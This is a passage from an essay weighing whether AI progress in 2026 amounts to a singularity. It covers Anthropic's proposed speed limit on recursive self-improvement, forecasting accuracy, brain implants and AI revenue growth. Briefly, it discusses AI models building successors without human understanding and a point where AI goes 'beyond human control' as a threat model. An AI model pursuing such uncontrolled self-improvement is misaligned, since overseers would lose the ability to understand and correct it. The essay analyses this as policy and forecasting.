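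Anthropic may have made that future comparison harder to interpret by deciding to slow down. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on the general pace of AI development, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

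Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the details of Amodei's proposed speed limit. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI writes code that filters training data, as it has for years. At the other, which he calls "full RSI", AI models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. His proposed law would set a limit between these two ends by making companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

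Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It has also delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the delay had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers a 14-day wait almost useless. He calculates that if six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, the waits would delay that point by 84 days in total. Even that assumes research stops during each wait, whereas Anthropic could continue to use its older models. On the same assumptions, 90-day waits would add about a year and a half.

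The wait would matter more in a fast runaway than it does now. Suppose Anthropic needs six months to produce the next model, and each later model takes half as long as the one before. The 14-day wait would add about 8 percent to the time for the first model, but the sixth would take less than six days, so the wait would be more than twice as long as the development time. If every model had to wait 14 days before helping with its successor, there could be at most 26 generations in a year. That limit doesn't rule out the danger Häggström describes, though, since it arrives after six generations.

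The speed limit is evidence of what Amodei expects, not evidence that a runaway has begun. It is fairly weak evidence of his expectations, because two weeks does Anthropic little harm. The delay in training is stronger evidence, since AI companies compete to have the best model. But if Anthropic's progress levels off in 2027, outsiders will have trouble telling whether AI research ran into diminishing returns or the company held it back.

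### Forecasts that were too low

Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in a forecasting panel, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters in the table are people with unusually good records at predicting world events. FrontierMath tests hard mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming.

| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
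| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80 percent of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |
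| Large effects on GDP and employment | most forecasters: not by now | none so far |

The mathematics forecast was the least accurate. In December 2024, AI researchers expected such a result in about thirty years, and it came in less than two. Todd gave it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Still, forecasts that consistently miss in the same direction are easier to correct than forecasts that miss in both directions. Todd attributes his low numbers to two mistakes. He had assumed that progress might fall back from the faster trend that began in 2024, and he had thought about test scores in the wrong way. On a steady trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterward.

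Some people also forecast well at the time. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. It would have been roughly right to expect their predictions for the next six months to come true within six to 18 months. AI progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme when it appeared in 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict AI's success in mathematics, although a single correct forecast could be luck.

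If we had reached Vinge's prediction horizon, forecasts would miss in both directions by growing amounts, people who corrected their mistakes would do no better the next time, and no group would reliably beat the others. Todd's scores show almost the reverse. But they mostly concern test results and revenue, which tend to follow trends. Someone could predict every row of the table correctly and still have no idea how people will live in 2035, so the scores are a limited test of Vinge's claim.

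It is also getting harder to measure what AI can do now. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already seemed much too conservative. METR had just estimated that a new model could do tasks of about 12 hours at that success rate, compared with five hours for the leading model when she made her forecast. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

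The problem remained in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This makes forecasting harder, because nobody can reliably extend a trend without knowing its current level. But the measurement difficulty is partly due to a shortage of good tests, which people can fix by writing longer and harder ones. It would become Vinge's problem only if people could no longer tell whether an AI system had done a task well. In mathematics they still can, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

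Forecasts of the more distant future disagree widely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel that Todd joined, published the results of a poll that asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. Hassabis expects AGI around 2030.

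Part of the gap comes from the question, since "every occupation" is a demanding standard. The institute also polled people in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and METR reported on Anthropic. If the panel moves its dates much earlier and the new dates prove accurate, the old ones were too late. If it keeps revising them without becoming more accurate, that would be some evidence for a prediction horizon.

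### Implants that restore lost abilities

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the auditory nerve. The merger forecast requires devices that read signals from the brain and pass them to a computer, and far fewer people have those. Neuralink, Musk's implant company, said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials.

Neuralink's device lets people with paralysis move a cursor, type and play games by thinking about movement. Other groups have turned brain signals into speech. In 2023, a team at Stanford University reported that a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly had used an implant to produce 62 words per minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Such devices can transform patients' lives, but they only bring patients closer to what most people can already do.

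More implants would not by themselves confirm Kurzweil's forecast, because Neuralink's present device would not make people more intelligent even if a million of them had it. Researchers could test the forecast by giving the same difficult problems to two groups of healthy people who use the same AI system, one through implants and the other through a screen. If both groups did equally well, any added intelligence would be coming from the AI, and the implant would only be another way to use it.

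Using a phone or an AI system isn't the merger with machines that Kurzweil expects, even though an AI system can help a person solve problems she couldn't solve alone. If such help counted as merging, the merger would have begun long ago, since people have also extended their memories with notebooks and their arithmetic with calculators.

The absence of a merger in 2026 doesn't count against Kurzweil either, since he expects it to begin only in the 2030s.

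### An economy that grows by about 3 percent

In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the world economy would grow by 3.3 percent that year and the American economy by 2.4 percent. Todd wrote in October that AI had not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Economists usually call growth explosive when it reaches 30 percent a year, about nine times the forecast for the world.

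To fit a hyperbola, the world economy's growth rate would have to keep rising as output rose. High growth alone would not be enough. China's economy grew by roughly 10 percent a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, and then slowed.

The revenue of AI companies looks more like a hyperbola. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he had data for, it was growing 8-fold a year. The doubling time therefore fell from about seven months to about five, then to four.

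But Todd also shows how this could happen without any feedback. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, though neither company's growth rate has changed. The combined growth rate can approach tenfold a year but can't exceed it.

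AI revenue is also still tiny compared with the world economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, less than 0.1 percent of world output. If that grew eightfold in a year, and every dollar counted as extra output, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to world growth, which an ordinary recession could hide. A second year at that rate would add about 5 points, which would be obvious. Current growth figures therefore show that an economic explosion has not happened, but they are little help in predicting whether one could start within a few years.

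Bottlenecks and slow adoption can make economic output lag behind AI's abilities. A newer reason is that AI companies keep their best models to themselves. The analyst Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that their unreleased models are more powerful than the ones the public can use. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. A model that can do a month of engineering in a day adds almost nothing to GDP if only its developer uses it, mainly to build another model.

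### The claim that is true

"We are in the singularity" is true in December 2026 in the weak sense that AI is progressing very fast. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as fast as last year.

But the weak sense was also true in 2024 and 2025, when AI was already progressing very fast by the standards of any other technology. A speaker could have made the same claim in each year from 2024 to 2026 and been right, even though the pace may have doubled over that time. A listener also can't tell from the claim whether AI or larger budgets caused the progress, or whether to expect it to continue. She would learn more from METR's estimate of 1.9, even with its range of 1.1 to 2.9.
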